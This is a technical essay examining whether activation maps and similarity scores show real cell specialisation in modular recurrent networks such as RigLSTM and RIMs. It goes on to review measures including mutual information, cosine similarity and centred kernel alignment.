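In this formula, $k$ indexes the views, not the cells to keep, and $h_j$ is the state that cell $j$ carries in from the previous step. A cell's relevance is the sum of its scores over all the views, and the network updates the cells with the highest relevance. The digit network for which Wang and colleagues report accuracy has six views and updates five of its six cells at each step, so exactly one cell is inactive at any pixel.

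Each active cell then applies top-k selection twice more. It keeps the views with the highest $s_{kj}$ and replaces the others with zeros. It does the same with the other cells' states, ranked by their inner product with its own. For the digit experiments, Wang and colleagues describe keeping as many views and as many other states as there are active cells, in this case five. But each cell has only five others, so by that description every active cell reads from the whole network, and the cells are far from encapsulated.

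The chosen views and states, together with the cell's own state, go into an ordinary LSTM update, which produces a candidate state $\tilde{h}_j$. The last step, the soft state update, mixes the candidate with the old state:

$$h_j^{\text{new}} = \alpha\, h_j + (1-\alpha)\, \tilde{h}_j$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a softmax that compares the old state and the candidate with the selected views and the other cells' states. If $\alpha$ is 0.95, the cell's hidden vector moves only a twentieth of the way towards the candidate. The map shows the same white pixel as when $\alpha$ is 0.05, so it doesn't show how much the cell changed. The LSTM's separate memory vector is not averaged this way, so it can change a lot while the hidden vector hardly moves.

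### Cell choice depends on a single vector

The K views are supposed to give different cells different information, and they do affect what an active cell receives. They play no such role in deciding which cells are active. Since the relevance of a cell is a sum of inner products with the same state, the views can be added together first:

$$s_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k \cdot h_j = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k\right)\cdot h_j = u \cdot h_j$$

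The input therefore affects the choice of cells only through one vector, $u$, which is the same for every cell. A single linear map of the pixel could produce $u$ just as well as six maps could.

The sum can also hide a strong match. Suppose there are two views, and one cell scores 3 on the first and −3 on the second, while another scores 0.5 on both. The first cell has the strongest single match, but its relevance is 0 and the second cell's is 1, so the second ranks higher.

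For binary digits, $u$ can take only two values in the entire dataset, one for stroke pixels and one for background pixels. So at any step, two numbers per cell determine the choice: the cell's score if the next pixel is a stroke and its score if the next pixel is background.

An invented network with three cells illustrates this. The network selects two cells at each step, and $u$ is (1, 0) for a stroke pixel and (0, 1) for a background pixel. The example holds all three states fixed, even those of the selected cells, to isolate the effect of the selection rule.

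| Cell | State | Score on a stroke pixel | Score on a background pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cells kept | | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |

For any digit, the map of cell 1 is a white digit on black, the map of cell 2 is its exact negative, and the map of cell 3 is plain white. The digit appears in the first two maps because the value of the current pixel goes directly into the rule that decides what is white. The cells have not processed anything. Their states never change, so they store nothing about the image, and the network has no output and no training. The maps therefore don't show that cell 1 is a stroke cell or that cell 2 is a background cell.

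The maps are complementary partly because two of the three cells are kept at each pixel, so exactly one is off. If one cell is off on strokes and a different one is off on background, those two must have complementary maps. Even if the states were random and a cell's scores on strokes and background were unrelated, different cells would be off in the two regions two times out of three.

Cell 3 has a blank map, but in a real network it could do most of the computation. If the network kept one cell instead of two, with the same state and scores, cell 1 would win on strokes, cell 2 would win on background, and cell 3 would never be active.

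In a trained RigLSTM the cells' states change, so earlier pixels affect which cells are updated. Suppose an update on a stroke pixel moves the state of cell 1 to (0.1, 0.9). If the next pixel is also a stroke, the three cells' scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so cell 1 stops being updated in the middle of the stroke. While it is inactive, its state and its two possible scores stay fixed. It can become active again only when the pixel value changes or when the score of an active cell falls below its own. Maps from a trained network can therefore be much less clean than those of the three fixed cells, and a map that closely follows the digit suggests that the ranking of the cells for each pixel value stayed fairly stable across the image.

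Training also influences this choice less in RigLSTM than in RIMs. In RIMs, the attention weight scales a cell's input, so the error at the end of the sequence can adjust the queries of active cells. In Wang and colleagues' equations, the relevance $s_j$ only determines which cells are in the top k. A small change in $s_j$ usually leaves the top k the same and so does not affect the output. The views and states do learn, but through their other role as inputs to the LSTM updates. Cells may still develop useful patterns of activity, but training does not directly reward the network for picking the right cell.

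### Newer selection rules

Many recent sequence models also update only part of their state at each step, and most choose which part without using the state. In *MoM* (Mixture-of-Memories; Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a language model has four memories and updates two of them for each token, plus a fifth that it always updates. It chooses the two by scoring each memory with a linear function of the current token's vector. If such a rule received binary pixels directly, each memory's map could only be all white, all black, the strokes or the background, and the last two would look like specialisation. In the upper layers of a language model, the token's vector already carries some context from the layers below, so the choice can reflect more than the current token.

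Afzal, Bick and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in *Raven*, which divides its memory into slots, updates the top few and freezes the rest. They leave out the term that would even out the use of slots because they want a detail that the model must recall much later, such as a passkey, to get a slot that ordinary text doesn't overwrite. A slot that is almost always inactive may therefore be working as intended.

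They also describe a rule at the opposite extreme, which ignores the input's content. A model with sliding-window attention overwrites its slots in rotation, so the choice of slot depends only on the time step. With six slots and rows of 24 pixels, each slot's map would show the same vertical stripes for every digit.

In *Beyond Magnitude*, Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of competition from RIMs to mixture-of-experts language models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. They thought the full attention step would take too much computation at that scale, so they used a rule that needs less. The rule scores each expert by how much better that expert matches the current token than a running average of tokens, so that features shared by nearly all tokens count for less. The average token serves as a baseline for the real input, much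 as the null input does in RIMs.

*Switching Linear Attention*, by Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), describes a model in which the stored state affects which components are updated. Each component predicts part of the incoming information from what it has stored. It then receives a share of the update in proportion to a weight that combines a preference based on the input with the accuracy of its prediction. Lee and colleagues contrast this with Mixture-of-Memories, where the previous state has no influence on the choice. RIMs and RigLSTM also use the state, but only to measure how well it matches the input. Here, as in the experiment with altered digits, a component gets a larger share of the training or updating when it has performed better. Lee and colleagues still found that a few components could take over nearly all the updates, so they added a balancing term and random noise during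 training to prevent this.

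## What do the maps of digit strokes and background show?

Before the digit maps, Goyal and colleagues had plotted which cells of RIMs were active during a copying task. The network receives ten random digits from 0 to 8, then a long run of zeros, then a 9, which is the signal to reproduce the ten digits. The plot has time along one axis and the cells along the other, with active cells in black. The pattern of active cells during the run of zeros visibly differed from the pattern in the rest of the sequence.

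This fits their explanation of how the network handles long gaps. A cell that stays inactive through the zeros keeps its state exactly, including anything it has stored about the ten digits. The length of the gap then matters little, and the network copied as well after 200 zeros as after the 50 it had trained on. However, the plot doesn't show that the inactive cells are the ones that store the digits.

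Part of the pattern also follows from the selection rule. The input is the same throughout the gap, and an inactive cell's score can't change while its state and the input stay the same. Cells that become inactive early in the gap will therefore tend to stay inactive, whatever they contain.

As the paper describes the task, 0 is both the filler and one of the digits to be copied, and about seven in ten sequences contain at least one 0 among their ten digits. If the choice of cells depends only on the current input, the pattern seen during the gap should appear for one step at each of those zeros, but it should not if the choice depends on the stage of the task. Goyal and colleagues don't report whether the pattern appears there.

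### Looking for roles in other tasks

Goyal and colleagues had expected a similar split between stroke pixels and empty pixels, but for digits they published only accuracy figures, not maps. They did look for a visible match between cells and content in videos of four bouncing balls. They cut each frame into six horizontal strips, assigned one strip to each of six cells, and let four cells be active at a time. Early in training, the active strips closely matched the positions of the balls. The match later weakened, even though the network had become better at predicting where the balls would go. They suggest that the network no longer needed to attend to the balls constantly because their motion was predictable.

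Here the closest match between a map and the visible content came early in training, when predictions were worse, so a close match is not a reliable sign of a well-trained network.

Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, used similar plots for agents that move around small grid worlds. Their network has five cells, called modules, and normally updates three of them at each step. In two of the worlds, they found that every cell was active at some point. In a third, the agent sees an object, walks down a hallway and has to choose the branch that leads to a matching object. Madan and colleagues inspected 20 episodes by eye and found that cell 5 was always active when the agent was about to reach the goal, and cell 2 was always active when it reached the junction. They concluded that the cells had taken on specific roles.

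Chance is not a plausible explanation for a record of 20 out of 20. If the network activated three of its five cells at random, a given cell would be active at one chosen moment in all 20 episodes about once in 27,000 tries. But a cell that is active nearly all the time would also have a perfect record, and Madan and colleagues found in one of the other worlds that some cells were consistently more active than the rest. Evidence that cell 5 has a role near the goal would require comparing its activity there with its activity elsewhere, which they don't report. The agent's view also changes as it approaches the goal, so the cell may be responding to an object in view rather than helping the agent reach the goal.

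### The maps of three digits

Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to RigLSTM and sequential MNIST. Each row of their figure shows one of three test images, all 24 by 24 pixels, followed by an activation map for each of the six cells, numbered 0 to 5. In the maps, white means active and black inactive, the reverse of the colours in the copying plot.

Wang and colleagues pick out two of the six cells. Cell-4 is active mostly on the strokes, and cell-0 shows the opposite pattern. They write that cell-4 seems to capture the strokes and cell-0 the background. From this they conclude that each cell has a different function and that "the whole network is well modularized".

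A second figure gives similarity scores for the same three images at a single time step, the 289th. For each image, one matrix gives the scores between the six views of the pixel and the six cells, and another gives the scores between cells. Wang and colleagues describe the scores as diverse. They found the pattern between views and cells more stable than the pattern between cells. In their examples, cell-1 favours input-4 (one of the six views) and cell-4 "dislikes" input-2. They suggest the pattern is more stable because a cell may need information from a particular view at every time step.

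Several observations support this interpretation. During training, the network received only the correct digit for each image, with no labels for the strokes. The same two cells show the same two patterns in all three examples, although their states change as the network reads and could have reversed the pattern at any point. The pattern also carried over to longer sequences than the network had seen in training. It had trained only on images of 14 by 14 pixels, which take 196 steps to read, while the maps come from sequences of 576 steps.

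The maps also have an advantage over most plots of neurons, which show values that may not affect the rest of the network. A black pixel in these maps means that the network left a cell's state unchanged at that pixel. If cell-4 is black on most of the background, for example, most background pixels did not change its state.

This could help with larger images. Going from 14 to 24 pixels makes each run of background about 1.7 times as long, and a cell that is inactive on the background doesn't have to carry its contents through those extra steps. RigLSTM did classify the enlarged digits better than RIMs or an ordinary LSTM. The explanation is incomplete, because the runs of stroke pixels grow by the same factor and cell-4 updates on those. It is still a reasonable hypothesis, and Goyal and colleagues proposed a version of it four years before these maps appeared.

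### Following pixel values

A cell can have a stroke-shaped map without recognising strokes. Because the pixels are binary, each of the six views takes only two values, and the network compares the cells' states with one of two vectors. If the cells' ranking for each vector stays the same, every map is all white, all black, a copy of the digit or its negative.

The description of cell-4 as active on strokes is accurate, but "active when the pixel is 1" is just as accurate and assumes much less. A stroke is a group of neighbouring pixels with a width and a direction. A copy of the input image would match the strokes perfectly without any analysis of these properties.

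A map is more informative where it differs from the image than where it agrees. The input has only two values, so if a cell is active on one background pixel and inactive on another, the difference must come from the states of the cells. If cell-4 stayed active for two pixels after each stroke, or missed the first pixel of each stroke but not the second, that would show that earlier pixels affect the selection and give some idea of how. Wang and colleagues say that cell-4 is active "mostly" on strokes, so there are exceptions, but they don't say where.

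Setting one pixel in the middle of a thick stroke to 0 would also help. A cell that only follows pixel values will switch off there, while a cell that keeps track of the stroke could stay active, because the pixels to the left and in the row above have already arrived and indicate that the stroke continues. Adding a single white pixel to an empty area is less useful, because even a perfect stroke detector could not distinguish that pixel, at the moment it arrives, from the top of a new stroke.

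The large solid areas in a map need no special explanation either. An MNIST image starts with several blank rows, which reach the network as dozens of identical inputs. Suppose the network updates five cells and cell-4 has the lowest score on this background. It will tend to stay inactive while the same input repeats, like a cell that becomes inactive early in the gap of the copying task. The finished map would make cell-4 look as if it consistently avoids the background, but a single low score at the top of the image could have produced the whole black area.

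Maps from colour images would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues also ran RigLSTM on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, but they report accuracy and show no maps. Each pixel in these photographs has three channels with 256 possible levels each, so a cell whose map followed an animal's outline could not be copying a single binary value, though it might still be responding to brightness or colour.

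### Counting the black pixels

The number of cells active at each step limits what the six activation maps can look like. Wang and colleagues list RigLSTM with five of its six cells active in their table of accuracy on digits, but with four active in their table of running times on the same task. The caption of the activation maps gives neither number.

If five of the six cells are active at each pixel, that pixel is black in the inactive cell's map and white in the other five, so the six maps together contain 576 black pixels. If cell-4 is active on every stroke pixel and no background pixel, and cell-0 does the reverse, their two maps contain all 576 black pixels and the other four maps must be completely white. With four active cells, the six maps contain twice as many black pixels.

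| | Five of six cells active | Four of six cells active |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixels in all six maps | 576 | 1,152 |
| Black pixels in two exactly complementary maps | 576 | 576 |
| Black pixels left for the other four maps | 0 | 576 |
| Average share of steps on which each of those four is active | 100% | 75% |
| Share of all cell updates made by those four | 80% | 75% |

The real maps are only mostly complementary, but this changes little in the first case. If cell-4 were black on 90% of the background and cell-0 on 90% of the strokes, the other four cells would have about 58 black pixels in total and would be active on more than 97% of steps on average.

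With five active cells, a clean division between cell-4 and cell-0 leaves no visible difference among the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that each cell has its own function, but four of the six would have nearly identical white maps. Those four might do different things, since each contains 100 neurons and has its own weights, but the maps couldn't show it.

The names "stroke cell" and "background cell" are also misleading in this case. The network updates five cells at each pixel, and four of them are always the same. The fifth is cell-4 on strokes and cell-0 on the background. If 20% of the pixels belong to strokes, cell-4 accounts for only 4% of all the updates made while the network reads the image. Cell-4 is distinguished by having the lowest score on the background. It doesn't necessarily have the highest score on strokes, since any of the four cells that are always active could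 match stroke pixels better.

With four active cells, the conclusion is less restricted because one of the remaining four cells is inactive at each pixel. Which one it is could vary in an interesting way, or it could be the same one throughout, leaving three white maps and one black one. A reader can tell which setting Wang and colleagues used by counting how many of the six maps are black at any one position in the image. One black map means five active cells, and two mean four.

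### How opposite would two maps be anyway?

The figure is appealing partly because cell-0 and cell-4 contrast with each other. Some contrast is unavoidable when cells compete for a fixed number of places, because a place taken by one cell is not available to another. The size of this unavoidable contrast is easy to calculate for a network that picks its active cells at random.

Let $A_j$ be 1 if cell $j$ is active at a given step and 0 if it is not. The network always activates $k$ of its $N$ cells, so

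$$A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_N = k$$

The sum is the same at every step, which means that its variance is zero. The variance of a sum is also equal to the variances of all its terms plus the covariances of all the ordered pairs of different terms. Under random choice, every cell has the same variance $v$ and every pair has the same covariance $c$. There are $N$ cells and $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs, so

$$0 = Nv + N(N-1)c, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

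The ratio $c/v$ is the correlation between two cells. With six cells it is −0.2, whether the network updates one cell at a time or five. If it updates all six, nothing varies and the correlation is undefined. For example, when five cells are active, each cell is inactive with probability 1/6, and two cells are never inactive together. The covariance is therefore $0 - 1/36$, the variance is $5/36$, and the ratio is −1/5.

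The effect gets stronger as the number of cells falls. With five cells, as in the network of Madan and colleagues, the correlation is −0.25. With two cells, one of them active, it is −1, so their maps are exact negatives no matter what the cells do.

A correlation of −0.2 is too weak to account for the digit maps. If cell-4 is black on 90% of the background and cell-0 on 90% of the strokes, as in the example, their correlation is about −0.75, again assuming that strokes cover a fifth of the pixels. An author would naturally show the most opposite of the 15 pairs that six cells make, but over 576 steps of random choice, even that pair would rarely have a correlation much below −0.3. More importantly, random choice would produce speckled maps with no digit in them. The selection in these three images does track the input, so this part of Wang and colleagues' claim is well supported.

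Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because nobody would expect a rule that compares states with pixels to behave randomly. A stronger one is a six-cell version of the invented network with fixed states, in which each cell has an arbitrary score for stroke pixels and an unrelated score for background pixels.

With five of six cells active, the lowest-scoring cells on strokes and on background differ with probability 5/6. When they do, their maps are exact negatives with a correlation of −1, one of them shows the digit, and the other four maps are white. With four of six active, two cells are inactive on strokes and two on background. These are the same two cells with probability 1/15, so the network would have an exactly complementary pair in the other 14 cases out of 15.

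This selection rule should therefore produce a clear stroke map and a clear background map even if the cells have no functions. The comparison is idealised, since the states in a real RigLSTM change at almost every step and could change the ranking. Still, it makes the contrast between cell-0 and cell-4 weak evidence of learned roles. If training had a visible effect, it was to keep the ranking steady while the states changed. Checking this would require maps from the same network before training, which Wang and colleagues don't show.

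### Similarity scores at step 289

The matrices of similarity scores give numbers for the match between cells and views, but their value as separate evidence depends on which pixel they describe. Each row has 24 pixels, so twelve rows take 288 steps, and step 289 is the first pixel of row 13, or the second if the count starts from zero. Either way, it is at the left edge of the image, about halfway down. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image with a margin around them, so this pixel is almost always background.

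All three pairs of matrices therefore very probably describe the network's response to the same input, a 0. They don't show how the cells match a stroke pixel, even though they are meant to support a claim about the difference between strokes and background. A matrix from step 300, in the middle of the same row, would have been more likely to show the response to a stroke pixel in at least one of the images.

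This also offers a simple explanation for the stability that Wang and colleagues noticed. Each score between a view and a cell is an inner product, $x_k \cdot h_j$. If the pixel is 0 in all three images, $x_k$ is the same vector each time, and only the cell's state $h_j$ can vary. In a score between two cells, $h_i \cdot h_j$, both vectors can vary. Other things being equal, the scores between views and cells will therefore change less from image to image. The stability may be unrelated to whether cells need a particular view throughout the sequence, which a single time step couldn't show anyway.

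The low score between cell-4 and input-2 is not independent evidence either. If cell-4 is usually inactive on background, the sum of its scores with the six views must usually be among the lowest there, so at least one of those scores will probably be low. The matrix then shows, in more detail, the same inactivity as the black pixel in the activation map.

Only active cells select views and read from other cells. If cell-4 was inactive at step 289, its scores had no further effect at that step, and its row or column would show a selection that the network never made.

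### Three images from one network

Wang and colleagues present the three digits as examples and don't say how they chose them. Even three randomly chosen images would be weak evidence about the rest. If only 37% of test images showed the pattern, three random images would all show it about one time in twenty, so finding it in all three can't rule out, at the usual 5% level, that most images lack it. The figure is even weaker evidence if they picked the clearest examples.

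The maps also don't show whether the network classified these three digits correctly, and it got about two in five images of this size wrong. If the maps are equally clean for the images it gets wrong, separating strokes from background is not enough to identify the digit. If they are messier for those images, that would be some evidence that the separation helps, although a badly written digit could cause both the messy map and the wrong answer.

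The maps appear to come from a single trained network. The numbering of the cells is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect cell-4 to follow strokes in a second network trained from a different random start. Repeated runs would show whether some pair of cells divides up the image this way each time. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs for the digit task, though they did repeat their experiments with bouncing balls and with agents in grid worlds.

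Later publications don't seem to have added any evidence. The paper has a single posted version, from November 2023, with no journal reference. It gives an address for the source code, and the missing evidence would take little computing time to produce. According to the paper's timings, RigLSTM needs about 1.6 seconds to process a batch of 64 images of 24 by 24 pixels with four cells active. At that speed, recording which cells are active in a trained network for all 10,000 MNIST test images would take a little over four minutes.

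## How can specialisation be measured instead of judged by eye?

Recording the activity of six cells on all 10,000 MNIST test images would produce 60,000 activation maps, too many to inspect. Researchers can instead reduce each map to a number. The simplest numbers measure how well one cell's activity fits one label, such as "stroke". Others compare the states of two cells, or score how a whole set of cells divides up a task. All are more precise than a visual impression, but several can be high for reasons unrelated to specialisation.

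### One cell and one label

Suppose 20% of the pixels in a 24-by-24 image belong to strokes, and a cell is active on 80% of the stroke pixels and 20% of the background pixels. The cell is then active on about 92 stroke pixels and 92 background pixels. Its map is four times as dense on the strokes as elsewhere, so the digit would be easy to make out.

A selectivity index turns this contrast into a number. A common form, borrowed from neuroscience, divides the difference between the two rates by their sum:

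$$\text{SI} = \frac{r_{\text{stroke}} - r_{\text{background}}}{r_{\text{stroke}} + r_{\text{background}}}$$

The index is 1 for a cell active only on strokes and −1 for a cell active only on background. Here it is 0.6.

Dividing by the sum removes the overall level of activity, so a cell that is active on 4% of the strokes and 1% of the background also has an index of 0.6. The index also depends on whether we count active or inactive steps. This matters in a network that updates five of its six cells, where most cells are active most of the time. A cell that is active on every stroke pixel and on 60% of the background has an index of 0.25. Counting its inactive steps instead gives rates of 0% and 40% and an index of −1, the most extreme value possible.

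Mutual information, the quantity behind the sensitivity score in the first section, has neither problem:

$$I(S;A) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here $S$ is the label (stroke or background), $A$ is the cell's state (active or inactive), and the two terms on the right are the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before and after the state is known. For the 80-to-20 cell, the calculation is:

| Cell's state | Share of steps | Strokes among those pixels | Uncertainty about the label |
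|---|---|---|---|
| Not known | 100% | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| Active | 32% | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| Inactive | 68% | 6% | 0.32 bits |

Weighting the last two rows by their share of steps gives an average of 0.54 bits. The cell's state therefore provides 0.18 of the label's 0.72 bits of information, or 25%. The unit in the first section, which was active on 10% of the background instead of 20%, provided 38%.

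A quarter is little help in guessing whether a pixel is stroke or background. Guessing "background" every time is right for 80% of pixels. Knowing the cell's state doesn't improve on this, because background is still the best guess when the cell is inactive, and stroke and background are equally likely when it is active. The cell that is active on 4% of strokes and 1% of background has the same index of 0.6 but provides only about 0.005 bits.

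Mutual information estimated from a limited sample is rarely zero, even for a cell unrelated to the label. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) corrects for this in a language model by randomly shuffling which expert handled which token, while keeping each expert's total use the same. It then reports how far the real score exceeds the shuffled one. For images, shuffling individual pixels would give too low a baseline, because neighbouring pixels are usually alike. Comparing a cell's map of one digit with the pixels of another digit would preserve the runs of similar pixels and the blank margins.

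A perfect score doesn't show that a cell has learned anything. In the three-cell network with fixed states, cell 1 has a selectivity index of 1 and provides all 0.72 bits, although it stores nothing and the network was never trained. Testing whether a selective unit matters to the network's performance requires removing it.

### Inner product, cosine and correlation

Wang and colleagues show similarity scores beside their maps. These scores are inner products, which depend on the lengths of the two vectors as well as their directions. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by both lengths. Pearson correlation does the same after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. The table compares an invented input vector, (3, 1, 2), with the states of three cells.

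| Cell | State | Inner product | Cosine | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) | 1.4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | (0.5, 0.9, 0.7) | 3.8 | 0.82 | −1 |
| C | (0.8, 0.6, 0.7) | 4.4 | 0.96 | 1 |

A rule that keeps the two highest inner products selects C and B. It leaves out A because A's state is short, even though it points in exactly the same direction as the input. It selects B because all of B's entries are fairly large, even though B has the opposite pattern to the input, with its smallest entry where the input has its largest. Doubling any cell's state would double its score without changing the state's direction. A high score in RigLSTM can therefore come from a close match, a long state vector or both.

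Cosine isn't always the better choice. RigLSTM selects cells by inner product, so the inner product is the right measure for explaining which cells it updates. Cosine is better for showing that a cell's state points the same way as an input. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean, so it makes most sense for two series of activity over time, like the correlations between maps in the previous section. The average over a cell's neurons rarely means anything, since a value that one neuron stores as positive could just as well be negative in another.

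Cosine similarity can also be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple models that learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of the two. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Multiplying the second entry of every item vector by 0.1 and the second entry of every user vector by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.98. Rescaling the first entries this way instead gives a cosine of −0.98.

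Whether training allows such rescaling depends on the penalty it uses to keep the numbers small. If the penalty is on the product of the user and item matrices, every such rescaling is equally good, and in a special case Steck and colleagues could make the cosine between every pair of different items exactly zero. A separate penalty on each matrix makes the cosines unique, but whether they are the best measure of similarity is an open question. In simulated data with 1,000 items in five known groups, the pattern of cosines varied widely between rescalings.

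The proof doesn't apply directly to RigLSTM, because the squashing curve in an LSTM limits each number in the hidden vector, which prevents free rescaling. But Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers often have different penalties. Cosine has at least one other known bias. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that, in the language model BERT, cosine understates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements.

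### Comparing cells across many inputs

Inner products and cosines compare the first neuron of one cell with the first neuron of the other, the second with the second, and so on. But two cells with separate weights may store the same information in different neurons. Suppose that two cells have the following states after reading four images:

| Image | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
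| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Each state of cell 2 is the corresponding state of cell 1 turned by 90 degrees, so the inner product is zero for every image even though both cells distinguish the images in exactly the same way. Low similarity scores between cells, like some of those in RigLSTM, are therefore weak evidence that the cells hold different information.

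Centred kernel alignment (CKA) solves this problem. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing layers of neural networks. The idea is to compute how similar each pair of inputs is according to the first set of states, do the same for the second set, and then compare the two tables of similarities. In its linear form, this reduces to

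$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the states of the two cells for the same inputs, with each neuron's average subtracted. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and is 1 for the two cells in the table.

The four measures ignore different things:

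| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| Inner product | Rotating both vectors together |
| Cosine | Rotating both vectors together; changing the length of either |
| Pearson | Changing the length of either vector; adding a constant to all its entries |
| Linear CKA | Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling either whole set of states |

Kornblith and colleagues avoided measures that stay the same under every reversible linear transformation, because such a measure gives the same result for any two sets of states with at least as many neurons as input examples, provided the neurons vary independently enough. They tested the alternatives on ten image networks with the same architecture but different random starts. For each layer, the most similar layer in another network should be the one in the same position. This was true 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with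 linear regression, and 1.4% with one version of canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method.

They also rejected mutual information for this purpose. If every layer of a network is reversible, all the layers hold the same information about the input, so mutual information can't distinguish them. It works for a single cell's on/off state only because that state discards almost all the information about the input.

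*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) also applied CKA to recurrent networks, and the scores grouped the networks by architecture on each of three tasks. Similarly, a high score between two cells of the same design may come partly from the design.

### Where kernel alignment goes wrong

CKA is too high when there are few inputs. If two cells with $p$ neurons each hold unrelated random numbers, their expected score on $n$ images is roughly $p/(p+n)$. With 100 neurons, that is 0.97 on three images, 0.5 on 100 and 0.01 on 10,000. A comparison based on the three digits in Wang and colleagues' figure would therefore make almost any two cells look the same. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses corrections for this bias. But *Centered Kernel Distance*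 (2026) points out that no estimator of CKA is completely unbiased, and uses a different measure.

CKA has problems that more data doesn't solve. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compares a set of states with a copy in which some of the points have been moved a long way in one direction. It proves that CKA between the two falls to a limit that is usually low, even if a flat boundary still separates the same groups of points in both. In a network that classifies small photographs, CKA fell to nearly 0 while a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving one point out of tens of thousands was enough to lower CKA, if the point moved far enough.

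The CKA score can also be high when it should arguably be low. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one. CKA values between the networks' early layers were high, although their filters looked drastically different and were not equally useful for classification.

Researchers often display the CKA similarity between every pair of layers as a coloured grid and draw conclusions from its pattern. Davari and colleagues retrained a network to keep its outputs while turning this grid into a chosen picture, such as a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining and between 85.3% and 85.7% afterwards. The grid can therefore change almost completely while the network performs nearly as well as before. Changing it this much took deliberate training, and Davari and colleagues don't conclude that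 ordinary uses of CKA are wrong. They recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity its measure captures.

Much of this sensitivity comes from the squares in the formula. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA depends on the square of the variance along a direction, so the few directions in which the states vary most dominate the score. If most of the variation in two digit cells comes from how far down the image they have read, CKA could be close to 1 even if they hold different information about the digit. Copying a neuron adds no information, but *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports that duplication alone can push the score towards zero.

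### Scoring a set of modules against known rules

None of these measures defines a correct division of labour. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) therefore generated tasks for which they knew the correct division. Each task has $R$ rules, which are different ways of computing the output from the input. At each step, the data generator picks a rule uniformly at random, independently of the input, and the network receives the rule's number along with the input.

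In the simplest tasks, the input is two random numbers and each rule adds them with different weights. In the recurrent tasks, the rule can change at every step of a ten-step sequence:

$$s_n = A_{c_n}s_{n-1} + B_{c_n}x_n, \qquad y_n = w^\top s_n$$

Here $c_n$ is the rule at step $n$, $x_n$ is the input and $s_n$ is the state of the process that generates the data. Each rule has its own matrices $A$ and $B$, so it determines how the old state carries over and how the input changes the state. The network has to predict $y_n$ or, in a classification version, its sign. Other tasks, designed for attention networks, require looking up and combining different items from the sequence under each rule.

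Mittal and colleagues compared four systems of about the same size:

- The *monolithic* system is one large network.
- The *learned-modular* system has one module per rule. Each module receives the input and the rule, and produces an answer and a confidence score. The output is the average of the answers, weighted by confidence.
- The *rule-selected* system, which they call Modular-op, computes the weights from the rule alone, but training still has to decide which module handles which rule.
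- The *ground-truth-modular* system assigns each rule to its own module from the start.

A learned-modular system with enough capacity can do anything a ground-truth-modular one can. If it does worse, training probably failed to find the ground-truth division.

Two metrics measure *collapse*, the degree to which modules go unused. If $p(m)$ is module $m$'s average share of the activation, they are

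$$C_A = \frac{R}{R-1}\sum_{m=1}^{R}\max\left(0,\tfrac{1}{R}-p(m)\right), \qquad C_W = 1 - R\min_m p(m)$$

$C_A$ adds up how far each module falls short of an equal share, while $C_W$ depends only on the least used module. Suppose there are four rules and four modules. Two modules handle one rule each, another handles two, and the last is never active. The shares are 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so $C_A$ is 0.33 and $C_W$ is 1, its worst value.

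Low collapse is not enough, because modules that activate at random all get equal use. Mittal and colleagues therefore added three metrics of specialisation, for which lower is again better. *Inverse mutual information* applies the earlier measure to modules and rules:

$$S_{IMI} = 1 - \frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}$$

In the example with four rules, the active module provides 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule, so the score is 0.25. *Alignment* starts from a table of how active each module is under each rule, and measures its distance from the nearest table that pairs every rule with a single module of its own:

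$$s_d = \min_{P \in S_R} d(A, P)$$

Here $A$ is the activation table and $S_R$ is the set of all such one-to-one pairings. *Adaptation* tests whether usage follows demand. It changes how often the rules occur, sorts the rules and the modules by frequency, and adds up the differences:

$$S_A = \text{average of } \big(|p_1 - q_1| + |p_2 - q_2| + \dots + |p_R - q_R|\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of the $i$-th rarest rule, $q_i$ is that of the $i$-th least used module, and the average runs over many random choices of the rule frequencies.

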